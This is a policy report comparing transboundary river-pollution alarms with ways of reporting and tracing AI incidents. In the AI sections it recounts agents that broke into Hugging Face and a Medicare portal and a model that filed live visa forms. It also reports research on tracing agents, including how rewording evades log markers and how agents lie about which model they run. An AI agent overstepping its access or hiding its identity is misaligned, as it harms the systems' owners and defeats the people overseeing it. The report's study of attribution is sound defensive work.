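| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI investigates without telling Australia | The investigation continues, and Australia receives new findings as updates |
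| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a public inbox | Even if the first warning goes out only now, the American centre sends it again at 5.42 a.m. if nobody has confirmed it |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Staff find the email | Australia's expert unit has had the report for 30 days |
| 14 and 15 September | Staff check the flaw after the weekend and confirm it | The check starts in August, on whatever day the warning arrives |
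| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | The decision unit has known since August, but the rules do not cover when ministers hear |
| 22 September | OpenAI briefs officials | Both sides have been able to exchange questions and documents since August |
| 24 September | The prime minister makes the breach public | The rules do not require publication |

The Danube rules would have removed about 30 of the 84 days that passed before an Australian official read about the intrusion, but they would not have shortened the 54 days that passed before OpenAI noticed it.

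The three-hour rule alone would have saved only about a day and a half, but it would also have exposed the bad address. According to Information Age, Services Australia's security operations centre works around the clock, but the agency checked the inbox for outside reports only once a day. It had staff on duty at 2.42 a.m. to handle an emergency, but the message did not reach them. A test every six months would have revealed this, because the first test message would have gone unconfirmed.

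A confirmation might also have led the agency and OpenAI to talk sooner. OpenAI's email offered a briefing, but the agency did not contact the company for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post relaying the Guardian's reporting. Australia therefore shares responsibility for the twelve days it went without a clear account.

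The rules would have done less to shorten the nine days the news took to reach the prime minister's office, because each Danube country runs its national system as it sees fit. The three-part alert centre would probably have helped a little, since it links technical staff to people with authority from the start. Those links were weak in Australia, where the prime minister's department (PM&C) concluded in its review that technical agencies should share information more quickly with the National Cyber Security Coordinator and others who advise decision-makers.

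The Danube system could have worked less well than the replay suggests, for two reasons. Its manual sets no deadline in hours for the first warning, so OpenAI could have argued that it was still checking whether the intrusion was real. Sending the warning through the American government would also have added a step, and officials might have wanted to protect an American company or study the case first. The Sandoz warning was late even though a government was responsible for sending it. A company could avoid this delay by telling the victim directly when it tells its own government.

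A procedure is needed even when leaders are in contact. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that Richard Marles met Sam Altman in September while Marles was acting prime minister, and that Marles said Altman had not mentioned the breach. Altman may not have known about it, because the people in a large company or government who meet ministers often don't read security logs.

Australia could also have used something like the Danube's informal message. By the end of July, OpenAI had admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and entered accounts on other services. An official could then have asked, without accusing the company of anything, whether any agent had accessed Australian government systems. OpenAI was already searching its past runs, so the question might not have produced an answer sooner. But once OpenAI found the intrusion, it would have had a government's question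 to answer and a named person to reply to.

### Whom to call about an AI incident

The nearest equivalents to the river alert centres are national computer emergency response teams, such as India's CERT-In. They collect reports of cyberattacks, help victims and pass technical warnings to one another. Many know their foreign counterparts through the international Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, and the EU has its own network. Since 2024 the United Nations has also kept a directory of diplomatic and technical contacts, named by governments, for serious cyber incidents. UN staff send these contacts test messages every six months, as the Danube secretariat does.

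An American official could therefore find someone to warn about a rogue AI agent in almost any other government. But the official is not obliged to write, and no common rule requires the recipient to confirm within hours. The official may also not know about the incident. The directory and the response teams exist mainly for attacks by outsiders, which the victim usually notices first. In an accident like the Medicare intrusion, the developer knows first and may not think to tell the emergency team in the affected country. OpenAI wrote to the agency that ran the portal. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, did not hear until 15 September, when Services Australia told it.

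The United States has begun to build a channel for AI companies to report incidents to the federal government. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models, which was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form, had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting them to federal officials. A day later, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

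Such a process could serve as the American part of an international alarm system if federal officials also had to warn the affected country. At present, authorities can receive different information about the same event. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, while California's officials said it fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by the research organisation GovAI. GovAI also points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved. Several jurisdictions already had reporting duties by then, but the incidents did not come to light through them.

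The affected countries are now writing their own rules. On 10 November 2026 Albanese announced a regulator for the most advanced AI companies operating in Australia. These companies will have to notify the government rapidly of incidents or face significant penalties. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the government had also accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in the country's rules. For now, companies decide how, when and what to report, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

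Some companies are setting up contact points themselves. OpenAI, for example, promised Australia a task force (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026), and the government's review recommended working with it. This should help Australia the next time an OpenAI agent causes an incident there, but it would not help if the agent belonged to Google or the victim were in Laos. If five large developers each made separate arrangements with 190 countries, they would need 950 arrangements, and someone would have to keep every address up to date. With one alert centre in each country, the companies and governments would need a single list of 190 addresses.

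## Finding the source when nobody admits to it

In the cases described so far, the sender of an alarm knew where the trouble began. Often the source is unknown, because a ship has emptied its tanks at night or rain has washed chemicals off thousands of fields. The state that finds the pollution then has to trace it to its source. An organisation that finds a strange AI agent in its server logs has the same problem and fewer tools for solving it.

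### Two ways of asking upstream

On the Danube, countries search for an unknown source of pollution one at a time, moving upstream. Suppose Hungary finds an unknown chemical just downstream of Slovakia. Hungary's alert centre sends the Slovak centre a request for information through the shared website, and the Slovak centre checks whether the source is on its territory. If it finds the source, it tells Hungary what it knows and handles the case like any other domestic accident. If it finds the pollution but not the source, it can ask Austria. The Hungarian centre keeps the case open and adds new measurements until someone finds the source.

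Staff can also send a combined "Request-and-Warning", which asks the upstream country for information and warns the downstream ones at the same time. ICPDR's manual recommends this option for the sake of transparency, and downstream countries get the warning without waiting for the search to finish. The weakness is that only the first upstream country receives the request, so the search stops there if its staff look carelessly or don't pass the request on.

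The Rhine's search notice goes to all the centres at once, upstream and downstream. Under the ICPR's warning plan, each centre also gets a copy of every question and answer, so a careless reply is easier to spot.

### The herbicide residue of January 2025

Metazachlor ESA is a breakdown product of metazachlor, a herbicide that farmers use mainly on oilseed rape. On 7 January 2025 the station at Bad Godesberg, near Bonn, measured 0.11 micrograms per litre in the Rhine, just above the 0.1 at which North Rhine-Westphalia reports the substance. All five centres upstream replied to the resulting notice within five days.

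| Date | Centre | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Düsseldorf | Sends the search notice; suspects farmland along the Moselle, a tributary |
| 10 January | Göppingen | A single discharge in Baden-Württemberg is very unlikely |
| 13 January | Basel | Below 0.005 micrograms per litre at Weil am Rhein from 30 December to 10 January, so Switzerland is not the source |
| 13 January | Strasbourg | Not detected; assumes that the source is further upstream |
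| 13 January | Koblenz | Suspects that rain washed correctly applied herbicide off fields; is testing samples from the Rhine and the Moselle |
| 15 January | Wiesbaden | No raised concentrations from its area |
| 28 January | Düsseldorf | Ends the search; places the likely origin near Karlsruhe between 5 and 7 January |
| 4 February | Koblenz | 0.14 micrograms per litre in the Moselle and its tributary the Saar, in samples covering 30 December to 12 January |

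Some of the replies conflicted. Staff in Strasbourg assumed the source was further upstream, where staff in Basel had found almost nothing. Staff in Düsseldorf settled on Karlsruhe as the source because their colleagues in Göppingen had by then reported raised values. A week after the search ended, samples from the Moselle supported what staff in Koblenz had thought all along.

Koblenz had seen the same pattern three months earlier. In October 2024 the concentration was 0.22 on the left bank at Bad Godesberg but 0.11 on the right bank at Bad Honnef, which pointed to a source on the left, where the Moselle joins the Rhine. Stored Moselle samples were then found to contain up to 0.46, according to ICPR's account of the 2024 messages. When the residue returned in December 2025, Düsseldorf closed the search after four days, and Koblenz again attributed the residue to spreading and rain.

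Finding the source did not stop the pollution. The farmers had apparently used the herbicide correctly, so there was no leak to plug and nobody to fine. The concentration at Bad Godesberg reached 0.13 on 30 January, two days after the search ended.

### The naphthalene of June 2025

On 9 June the Düsseldorf centre reported the naphthalene and related compounds at the Dutch border, and a day later it upgraded the message to a warning. The guide values are 0.1 micrograms per litre for a single compound of this kind and 0.5 for their sum. The sum peaked at 2.2, and individual samples showed 0.67 for naphthalene and 0.91 for methylnaphthalene. The centre thought the chemicals might have entered the river several kilometres upstream of the border.

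This search made much less progress. On 16 June Wiesbaden replied that it had found nothing unusual and that enquiries among the companies that discharge directly into the river had produced nothing. Düsseldorf partly lifted the warning the same day because the pollution had passed. It ended the search on 20 June, after 11 days, without identifying the polluter.

The centre suspected a ship. Similar compounds had appeared at the border in April. They returned in July, at 3.1 micrograms per litre, and the centre suspected that ships were repeatedly discharging residues after unloading around Duisburg. The compounds appeared again in September, at 1.3 micrograms per litre, but the centre never identified a ship responsible.

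### What makes a river traceable

Water flows one way, so a clean sample at Basel rules out sources upstream. Staff can also work out when a pollutant passed each point, using a computer model developed after the Sandoz fire. According to the ICPR's *Rhine Alarm Model*, the model covers the river from Lake Constance to the sea, along with four large tributaries, and is about 98% reliable. Staff in Düsseldorf must have made a similar estimate in January, when they linked a measurement at Bad Godesberg to Karlsruhe, 289 kilometres upstream and up to two days earlier.

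Large dischargers are also few, and the authorities know where they are. In October 2025, acesulfame, an artificial sweetener, reached 23 micrograms per litre near Bonn. Someone chose the wrong mailing list, so the search notice never reached the five centres upstream. The mistake had little effect, because staff soon identified an industrial park in Frankfurt as the probable source. Laboratories also keep samples, so in February Koblenz could test those taken from the Moselle over New Year.

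Most of this doesn't work for ships, because they move and their illegal discharges appear on no list of permits. In February 2025 a different chemical appeared at Bad Honnef at 1 a.m. and was gone by 7. The Düsseldorf centre filed a complaint against a boatman, but such cases depend more on the police than on chemistry. The method also fails when the source is outside the network, as Thailand has found with pollution from mines in Myanmar.

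### How OpenAI learned that it was the source

In July 2026 Hugging Face could see that an AI agent was attacking its systems. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes how the agent got in and moved between systems, and gives examples of the commands it ran. Such evidence does not include the name of the company running the agent. OpenAI, which was investigating odd behaviour in its own tests, asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that its agents had used. It learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because they were part of the attack (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026).

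The source became known because OpenAI was already looking and happened to contact the victim. Public evidence helped later, when everyone already knew whose agents were responsible. In September, outside researchers published Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which draws on a public trail left by some 700 agents.

### Searching the providers' logs

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest AI equivalent of a search notice. The victim and the provider each see only part of an attack, but if the agent uses a model on the provider's servers, the provider logs every request and the account behind it.

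The method uses a marker to link what the victim saw to the right log, in four steps:

1. An authority acting for the victim puts something distinctive where the agent will read it, such as an invented reference number in a file or an email.
2. It notes when the agent read the marker.
3. It sends the marker and a narrow time window to every provider that takes part.
4. Each provider searches its logs for that window and looks up the account behind any match.

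Searching for an exact string works almost perfectly if the agent's operator isn't trying to hide. It found every reference number that the team had planted in conversations. But a careful attacker can destroy the string by having another program reword everything before the model sees it, so for that case the team used traits such as a caller's mood or the layout of a page. One trait proves little because many sessions share it, but a secret combination of five is rarer. The provider reports a match if it finds at least three or four of the five, depending on the setting.

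| Setting | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewording | Found after rewriting aimed at the known traits | Unmarked sessions matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking tasks | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Even the small error rates in the last column can produce many false matches. If a provider had 10,000 conversations open during the window, a rate of 1.5% would produce 150 false matches for one real one. A stricter rule that requires six of the nine traits lowers the rate to 0.2%, or 20 false matches, but the search then finds only 79% of marked conversations. Staff could review a list that short, but it is far too uncertain for suspending accounts automatically. Evasion also makes attacks less likely to succeed. In separate runs, rewriting aimed at the traits cut a hacking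 agent's success rate from 39% to 17%.

These results come from laboratory tests with artificial conversations and a small hacking agent, and nobody has published a test on a large provider's real logs. The authority also has to get the agent to read a marker while the agent is still active. If the intrusion is already over, the victim could instead send the providers an unusual string that the agent must have read, such as an odd file name, since Chocron and colleagues count any unique piece of the agent's input as a possible marker. That works only if the provider still has the log, so if a company deletes its logs after 30 days, the string has to reach it before then.

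### Fingerprints and identity tags

A victim can also try to identify the model behind an attack. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes decoy servers with an ordinary-looking login that asks a visiting agent which model it runs on. Some also ask for a short note, because models differ in their wording. Two of these decoys identified the correct model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of attacks. Another decoy identified the correct harness (the software that gives the model its tools) out of four in 92% of attacks.

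Most of that success came from agents giving their own names. The declared names were enough to identify the model in 84% to 90% of runs, while writing style alone was enough in only 36% to 54%. The defender has to separate true names from false ones, since agents gave at least one false name in about a third of runs, usually that of an older model. If an attacker orders the agent to lie, the defender has to rely on weaker evidence such as writing style.

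Ordinary websites can try something similar without decoys. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and timing of 14 models. Their classifier scored up to 96% on F1, a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. But when they trained it on one harness and tested it on another, it did little better than guessing. Attackers can choose their harness, so the lower result is more realistic for an unfamiliar attacker. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reports an average F1 of 82% for recognising agents from their traffic with users, but the victim of an attack normally can't see that traffic.

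Even a correct fingerprint identifies only the model, which millions of people may use, just as identifying naphthalene in a river doesn't show who released it. A match helps an investigator decide whom to ask first, but it isn't proof. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) points out that someone can tune a weaker model to imitate another's fingerprint. Fingerprints would also have been little help in tracing the Hugging Face intrusion. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal research model did much of the work, and outsiders had no samples of its behaviour to compare.

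Agents could instead carry an identity tag. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that tags would help in responding to incidents, and that services could refuse agents without them. It also warns that attackers could use the tags to target particular agents. Such schemes were still at an early stage in November 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). A tag would help a company whose misconfigured shopping agent is flooding a website. It would do less against an agent that breaks in through a security flaw, because that agent bypasses the tag check.

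### Models that anyone can download

The hardest case is when an attacker runs an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on a computer they control. There is no provider and no account, and Chocron and colleagues leave such agents out of their method. If the attacker rents access to the same model from a hosting company, that company has logs and the method can work.

Fingerprinting still works to some extent on open-weight models, which included many of those in the decoy experiments. But it identifies only a file that anyone could have copied. Pasquini and colleagues describe a real campaign in which investigators identified a DeepSeek model and its harness because the attacker had accidentally exposed his own logs. Without such a mistake, police have to trace rented servers, payments and internet addresses, as they do with human hackers. Such an attacker is like the ship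 on the Rhine, which is not on any list of known dischargers and has left by the time anyone investigates.

### Who could send the notice

No office can currently send a search notice to all large AI providers and expect a reply. The Rhine's method suits AI better than the Danube's, because an agent has no "next country upstream" and the victim has to ask every provider at once. India's response team, which reported agents from several providers in Indian systems, would have needed to send such a notice. National response teams like India's are the obvious senders. The EU's AI Office can already demand information from providers of general-purpose models, but its powers are for enforcing the AI Act, and a victim in Australia or India cannot invoke them.

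The replies would also be less trustworthy than on the Rhine. When the public authority in Basel rules out a Swiss source, it is reporting on companies it can inspect. An AI provider would be searching its own logs, and in an accident like those of 2026 it might have to report itself. An independent party would need the right to check negative answers, at least occasionally.

### What secrecy and privacy law allow

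Privacy law is a smaller obstacle to some searches than it seems. In the Medicare case, the agent belonged to OpenAI, so there was no customer whose privacy needed protecting. Trade secrets and fear of being sued could still make a company reluctant to reply, but they are better reasons to limit the details than to refuse to answer.

If the agent belongs to a customer, the law matters much more. American law generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's communications from voluntarily handing over their contents, although it is unsettled how far this covers AI services. It makes an exception for emergencies that threaten life, but only for disclosure to American authorities. Britain and Australia have agreements under which they can order data directly from American companies in cases of serious crime. Most other countries must request legal assistance, which can take months.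 Since August 2026, authorities investigating a crime in one EU country have been able to order many online services in another to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. An accident may not be a crime, in which case none of these routes is open.

An authority can avoid part of this by using the search notice to ask only whether the agent ran on the provider's service. The provider can answer yes or no, and if it finds a match, it can stop the agent itself. The authority can leave the question of whose account it was until it has a court order. Chocron and colleagues designed their search along these lines. It runs inside the provider, so the authority sees nothing of unrelated sessions.

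The first question can still be dangerous, because a government could put a marker on a banned web page and ask every provider whose agent had read it. A river notice carries little such risk because it concerns a chemical. The method's designers want providers to accept requests only from authorised bodies, limit their number and keep records for audit. Someone would still have to decide which governments count as authorised, and providers would need the right to refuse a search unrelated to harm.

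## Hazard inventories and notice before new projects

The commissions also try to act before damage starts. On the Danube and the Rhine, governments list the sites where a serious accident could start and press the owners to make them safer. On the Mekong, where the main worry is new dams, a government must tell its neighbours about a project before building it.

### Ranking the Danube's dangerous sites

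The Danube list grew out of the cyanide spill at Baia Mare. In May 2000 Romania, Hungary, Ukraine and Slovakia agreed to list the risky sites along the Tisza, and in September the Danube commission extended the idea to the whole basin. Winkelmann-Oei, Varduca and colleagues (2001), in *Inventory of Potential Accidental Risk Spots in the Danube River Basin*, describe the method, which they took from the Elbe. Experts list the dangerous substances at a site and convert each amount into its class 3 equivalent, using the same formula as the alarm thresholds. The Water Hazard Index (WHI) is the logarithm of the total in kilograms:

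WHI = log10(E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ)

If a site stores 10 tonnes each of paraffin (class 0), caustic soda (class 1), ammonia (class 2) and acrylonitrile (class 3), the equivalents are 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 kg. They total 11,110 kg, which gives an index of 4.05. The acrylonitrile alone would give 4, so the other three add little. A site counts as highly hazardous if its index is above 5. Reaching 5 takes 100 tonnes of a class 3 substance or 10,000 tonnes of a class 1 substance, and each further point takes ten times as much.

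The latest full inventory, ICPDR's *Accidental Pollution Hazard in the Danube River Basin* (2023), uses data from 2019 to 2021. It covers 1,010 sites, of which 473 score above 5. The 94 sites that score 7 or more account for 95% of the total hazard. The ten highest-scoring sites are mostly oil industry plants. An inspectorate with few staff can therefore cover most of the hazard by inspecting the highest-scoring sites first.

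Comparisons between countries are less reliable. Hungary reported 316 sites, of which 46 scored above 5, while Slovakia reported 39, of which 36 did. Slovakia probably left out its smaller sites, since the countries have no common rule for which optional sites to include. Some countries withheld data as confidential, and Montenegro sent none. Slovenia reported 2 sites in 2001 and 49 in 2021, mostly because its reporting changed, not its industry.

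The index also measures only what a site stores. A refinery with double-walled tanks gets the same score as one with rusty tanks if both hold the same amount of oil. ICPDR warns that the scores show potential danger, not actual risk. It reports that in 2025 its accident experts discussed simplifying the index and accounting for floods and earthquakes.

### An ash pond at Motru

Mines and power stations often store wet waste, called tailings, in ponds behind dams. The Danube countries rank these ponds with a second index, which covers more than the quantity and toxicity of the waste. Kovacs, Lohunova and colleagues (2020), in *Safety of the Tailings Management Facilities in the Danube River Basin*, work through the example of Motru, a pond in south-western Romania that holds fly ash. The Tailings Hazard Index (THI) is a sum of five scores:

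THI = capacity + toxicity + management + natural conditions + dam safety

| Component | How to score it | Motru | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | log10 of the volume in cubic metres | 1.5 million m³ | 6.2 |
| Toxicity | Water hazard class, 0 to 3; radioactive waste scores 4 | Class 1 | 1 |
| Management | 0 if rehabilitated, 1 if closed, 3 if active or abandoned | Active | 3 |
| Natural conditions | 1 for earthquake hazard, plus 1 if a 500-year flood would reach the site | Both | 2 |
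| Dam safety | 0 if the dam's safety factor is above 1.5; 1 if it is lower or unknown | Unknown | 1 |
| Total | | | 13.2 |

A score between 12 and 14 means high hazard. If the operator closed and fully rehabilitated the pond, the score would fall by 3 points to 10.2, which means medium hazard. An abandoned pond scores as high as an active one because nobody monitors it.

The countries found 335 ponds, 96 of them active. Romania has the most, with 152, but Serbia's 31 hold almost half of the waste and have 23 of the 34 highest scores. The figures for Serbia and Slovenia were still preliminary.

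ICPDR calls dam stability probably the most critical factor, but no one supplied a safety factor for any dam. Every pond therefore received the worst score of 1, and the ranking does not show which dams are sound and which are weak.

A companion index adds points for the number of people living within 10 kilometres downstream and for the size of the nearest river or lake. The 10-kilometre limit is based on past accidents, in which the waste usually travelled no farther than that over land. This helps protect villages near a dam but captures little of the risk to other countries. At Baia Mare the waste ran about 700 metres over land and then some 2,000 kilometres by river, according to Kovacs and colleagues' list of accidents. A government downstream would need a ranking that traces the risk along the river and across the border. The commission's current tailings project has begun to map such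 risks.

### The 261 questions

Inspectors can judge the dam itself with a checklist. The detailed version for working ponds has 38 questions to answer during a site visit and 223 to answer from documents. The questions cover the pond's design, water management, staff training, emergency plans, monitoring and closure. The inspector answers yes, mostly yes, mostly no or no. If there is no information, the answer is no, so an operator cannot improve its result by failing to provide documents.

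Answers earn from 4 points down to 1, and questions about faults that could cause an emergency count double. Whatever its average, a pond is "acceptable" only if every relevant answer is yes, and "acceptable with conditions" if some are mostly yes. A single no or mostly no makes it "unacceptable". A second figure shows what share of the answers were definite, so the reader can judge how far to trust the average score. For each fault, a catalogue lists short-, medium- and long-term repairs.

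The team tested the checklist at Baia Mare and then revised it, partly because the trainees wanted something more practical. The German Environment Agency's *Tailings Management Facilities (TMF) Safety Methodology* (2023) traces the wider method to projects in Ukraine, Armenia and Georgia that began in 2013.

The commission can only recommend the checklists. ICPDR's *Transboundary Accident Prevention and Control in the Danube River Basin* (2021) explains that binding duties come from elsewhere. The EU's Seveso Directive requires plants with large stocks of dangerous substances to have an accident prevention policy and emergency plans, and requires governments to inspect them. A separate EU directive covers mining waste, and a UNECE convention on industrial accidents places similar duties on states outside the EU. Even so, listing dangerous sites helps only if someone then inspects and repairs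 them. Nine years after the first inventory, a reservoir at an alumina plant in Ajka, Hungary, collapsed and released over a million cubic metres of caustic red sludge, killing ten people.

### The Rhine after Sandoz

After the Sandoz fire, the Rhine states made an inventory of warehouses and factories that held hazardous substances, and the commission drafted safety recommendations, according to ICPR's *Prevention of accidents and security of industrial plants*. The topics include devices that stop a tank from overfilling, pipeline leaks, which chemicals may be stored together, the loading of ships, and fire protection. The fire protection recommendations also cover firefighting water, which had carried the Sandoz pesticides into the river.

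In 1987 ministers also adopted the Rhine Action Programme, which dealt with everyday discharges as well as accidents. They wanted to cut inputs of dangerous substances by 50% between 1985 and 1995, and inputs of some heavy metals by 70%. The number of substances is uncertain because ICPR's *Priority substances* gives some 60, while ICPR's *The turning point the Sandoz accident* gives 40. The ministers also wanted salmon, extinct in the Rhine since the 1950s, to return by 2000.

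By 2000, factories and sewage works were releasing 70% to 100% less of most of these substances, according to the ICPR's *Rhine Action Programme (1987)*. *Transboundary Cooperation and Sustainable Development in the Rhine Basin* (Schulte-Wülwer-Leidig, Gangi and colleagues, 2018) reports that almost 8,900 adult salmon had returned by 2016, although the population could not yet sustain itself. Rotterdam had to dispose of about 1 million cubic metres of polluted harbour sludge a year, down from 10 million in 1987.

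The programme deserves only part of the credit. The Rhine countries had been building treatment plants since the 1970s, and concentrations of toxic substances were already falling. Governments and companies have spent more than €80 billion on these plants since 1970. The programme set a deadline and a measurable target for work that was partly under way, and the shock of the fire gave ministers public support to fund it. The headline result also excludes pollution from fields, which is harder to control.

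The German Environment Ministry's *Father Rhine shows signs of improvement* reports that Jürgen Trittin, then environment minister, credited the safety recommendations with a considerable fall in accidents. The fall in alarms from industry between 1989 and 2007 supports his view, though such counts depend on how hard people look. The recommendations also cost companies and downstream towns less than another Sandoz disaster would have.

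### Which Mekong projects need a hearing

An inventory covers existing plants. For new projects, the Mekong Agreement sets three levels of duty, depending on where and when a project takes its water and whether the water stays in the Mekong basin. The members adopted detailed procedures for these duties in 2003.

| Where and when the project takes water | The water stays in the basin | The water leaves the basin |
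|---|---|---|
| Tributary, any season | Notification | Notification |
| Main river, wet season | Notification | Prior consultation |
| Main river, dry season | Prior consultation | Agreement of all four members |

The rules are strictest in the dry season because there is the least water to share. As an exception to the rule in the bottom right-hand case, prior consultation is enough if all four members confirm that the river has a surplus.

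Notification means the state sends its neighbours the details before starting a project. For prior consultation, it submits its plans and studies to the commission's Joint Committee, which has one senior official from each member. The secretariat reviews the documents, the neighbours reply, and the committee tries to reach agreement within six months, a period it can extend. A dam across the main river needs prior consultation because it operates all year.

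The neighbours have no veto, and the rules are unclear on whether consultation ends after six months without agreement. The outcome of the first case depended on this question.

### Xayaburi from submission to construction

In September 2010 Laos submitted plans for a 1,285-megawatt dam at Xayaburi, in the north of the country. It would be the first dam across the Mekong's main channel below China. A month later, consultants working for the commission recommended that the members postpone all such dams for ten years, because too little was known about their effects on fish and sediment.

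When the Joint Committee met in April 2011, Laos said the consultation was complete and that more time would not satisfy everyone. Thailand and Cambodia wanted more study of the cross-border effects, and Vietnam asked for the ten-year delay. The officials passed the question to their ministers, who agreed in December that the river needed further study but did not clearly say whether Laos had to wait for it.

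Rather than wait, Laos hired the engineering firm Pöyry to assess whether it had met its obligations. Pöyry concluded that Laos largely had, but the firm's independence is open to doubt because it later won a contract to supervise construction. Work on roads and camps was already under way. Laos held the official ground-breaking ceremony in November 2012, and the dam began commercial operation in October 2019.

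Thailand had more influence than the consultation gave it, because it was the main customer. Its state electricity company signed a contract in October 2011 to buy about 95% of the power, six months after Thai officials asked for more study. Without that contract, the developers would have struggled to finance the dam. Thai villagers sued over the purchase, and Thailand's highest administrative court ruled against them in 2022.

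The neighbours' objections changed the design. The developer added better fish passes and gates low in the dam to let sediment through, at a cost usually estimated at about $400 million. The benefit is less clear, and the commission's pilot monitoring still found problems near the dam after it opened.

### Later dams and the Funan Techo canal

The next dispute was about which requirement in the table applied. In 2013 Laos notified its neighbours of the Don Sahong dam, near the Cambodian border. It argued that the dam blocked only one of several channels and so did not need prior consultation. The neighbours disagreed, and in 2014 Laos submitted the project for consultation. The members again failed to agree, and Laos built the dam.

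Starting with the Pak Beng dam in 2017, the members found a way to finish a consultation without approving or rejecting the project. They issued a joint statement asking Laos to make every reasonable effort to reduce cross-border harm, and an action plan for sharing data during design, construction and operation. They did the same for Pak Lay in 2019 and Luang Prabang in 2020. This arrangement gives the neighbours a say after the six-month consultation ends, when the design is often still changing. The consultation on another dam, Sanakham, began in 2020 and ran years past its six-month period after Thailand found the studies inadequate.

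Cambodia has since used an argument like the one Laos used at Don Sahong. Its Funan Techo canal is to run about 180 kilometres from near Phnom Penh to the Gulf of Thailand, so ships can reach the sea without passing through Vietnam. In August 2023 Cambodia notified the commission of the canal, classifying it as a tributary project. Vietnam asked for more information, because the canal could take water from the delta and its banks could block the annual floods that spread across the border. Critics pointed out that the canal also connects to the main Mekong. If it takes water from there in the dry season, the table requires at least prior consultation.

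Cambodia kept to notification and broke ground on the canal in August 2024. In April 2025 it signed a financing deal worth about $1.2 billion with a Chinese state company. Nobody outside the two governments could rule on which category was right, so Cambodia in effect chose its own procedure.

### An inquiry into the Bystroe canal

An outside panel did examine a similar dispute on the Danube. In 2004 Ukraine began deepening the Bystroe branch of the Danube delta so that ships could reach the Black Sea without using Romania's canal. The two countries share the delta, which is a protected wetland, and Romania objected.

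Both countries belong to the Espoo Convention, a UNECE treaty of 1991. It requires a state to notify its neighbours and let them comment on an environmental assessment before approving a project likely to cause significant harm across a border. If two states disagree about whether such harm is likely, either can call for an inquiry commission of three experts, and the inquiry goes ahead even if the other state refuses to take part.

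Romania made the first such request in August 2004. In July 2006 the experts unanimously concluded that the canal was likely to do significant harm across the border, including to fish and bird habitats. The treaty allows at most four months for an inquiry once the panel is in place, but Romania had waited almost two years for the findings. The first ships had used the canal in 2004.

The experts' opinion settled the factual question, and with it Ukraine's duty to notify and consult Romania, although they could not order Ukraine to stop. In 2008 the members of the convention found that Ukraine had broken its obligations and decided to issue a formal caution. Romania protested again in 2023 when Ukraine dredged the canal, which had become important for exporting grain during the war with Russia.

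The inquiry gave Romania a finding by independent experts that its fears were justified, which Vietnam has never had over Xayaburi or Funan Techo. The finding came too late to prevent the first works, and an inquiry is much more useful if construction has to wait for it.

### Whether consultation without a veto is worth having

Many campaigners regard the Mekong procedure as a formality, and the record supports them. In 2018 the Save the Mekong coalition boycotted the commission's public forum on Pak Lay because earlier consultations had not stopped or substantially delayed any dam. Laos went ahead with Xayaburi and Don Sahong without its neighbours' agreement, and by the time a government submits a dam for consultation, it has usually chosen the site, the developer and the customer.

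The commission and its supporters cite the design changes at Xayaburi, the action plans and the data. Before the procedure existed, Vietnam had no agreed way to obtain the engineering studies for a Laotian dam. It now receives them, along with a technical review by a secretariat that does not work for the developer. The commission has also published many of the documents for the later dams, so outside scientists can check them.

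Both sides are largely right, because they are judging different things. Consultation can improve a project that will go ahead anyway, especially if the changes cost little compared with the whole, but it is a poor way of deciding whether the project should go ahead. A veto would have let any one neighbour block Laos's plans indefinitely, and Laos is poor and has few exports as valuable as electricity. A better compromise would be to bar construction until independent experts have reported, with a firm deadline so that the neighbours cannot use the review merely to delay.

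### Notice before a powerful AI model

AI law has begun to develop its own inventories and advance notice. The EU and California decide which models deserve attention by how much computation was used to train them. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's law starts at 10^26. Like the Danube's hazard index, this measure reflects potential danger and leaves out safeguards. It is easy to calculate in advance, but a smaller model with fewer safeguards can be more dangerous than a larger one.

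| Rule | When the company must act | What it must provide | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing that the model will reach it | Notice of the model | European Commission, which keeps a public list |
| EU code of practice | Usually by the time of release | A report on the model's risks and safeguards | AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | By the time of release | A report on the model; the largest developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk | The public |
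| California, SB 53 | Normally every three months | The largest developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| China, 2023 generative AI rules | Before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion | A security assessment and registration | Chinese authorities |

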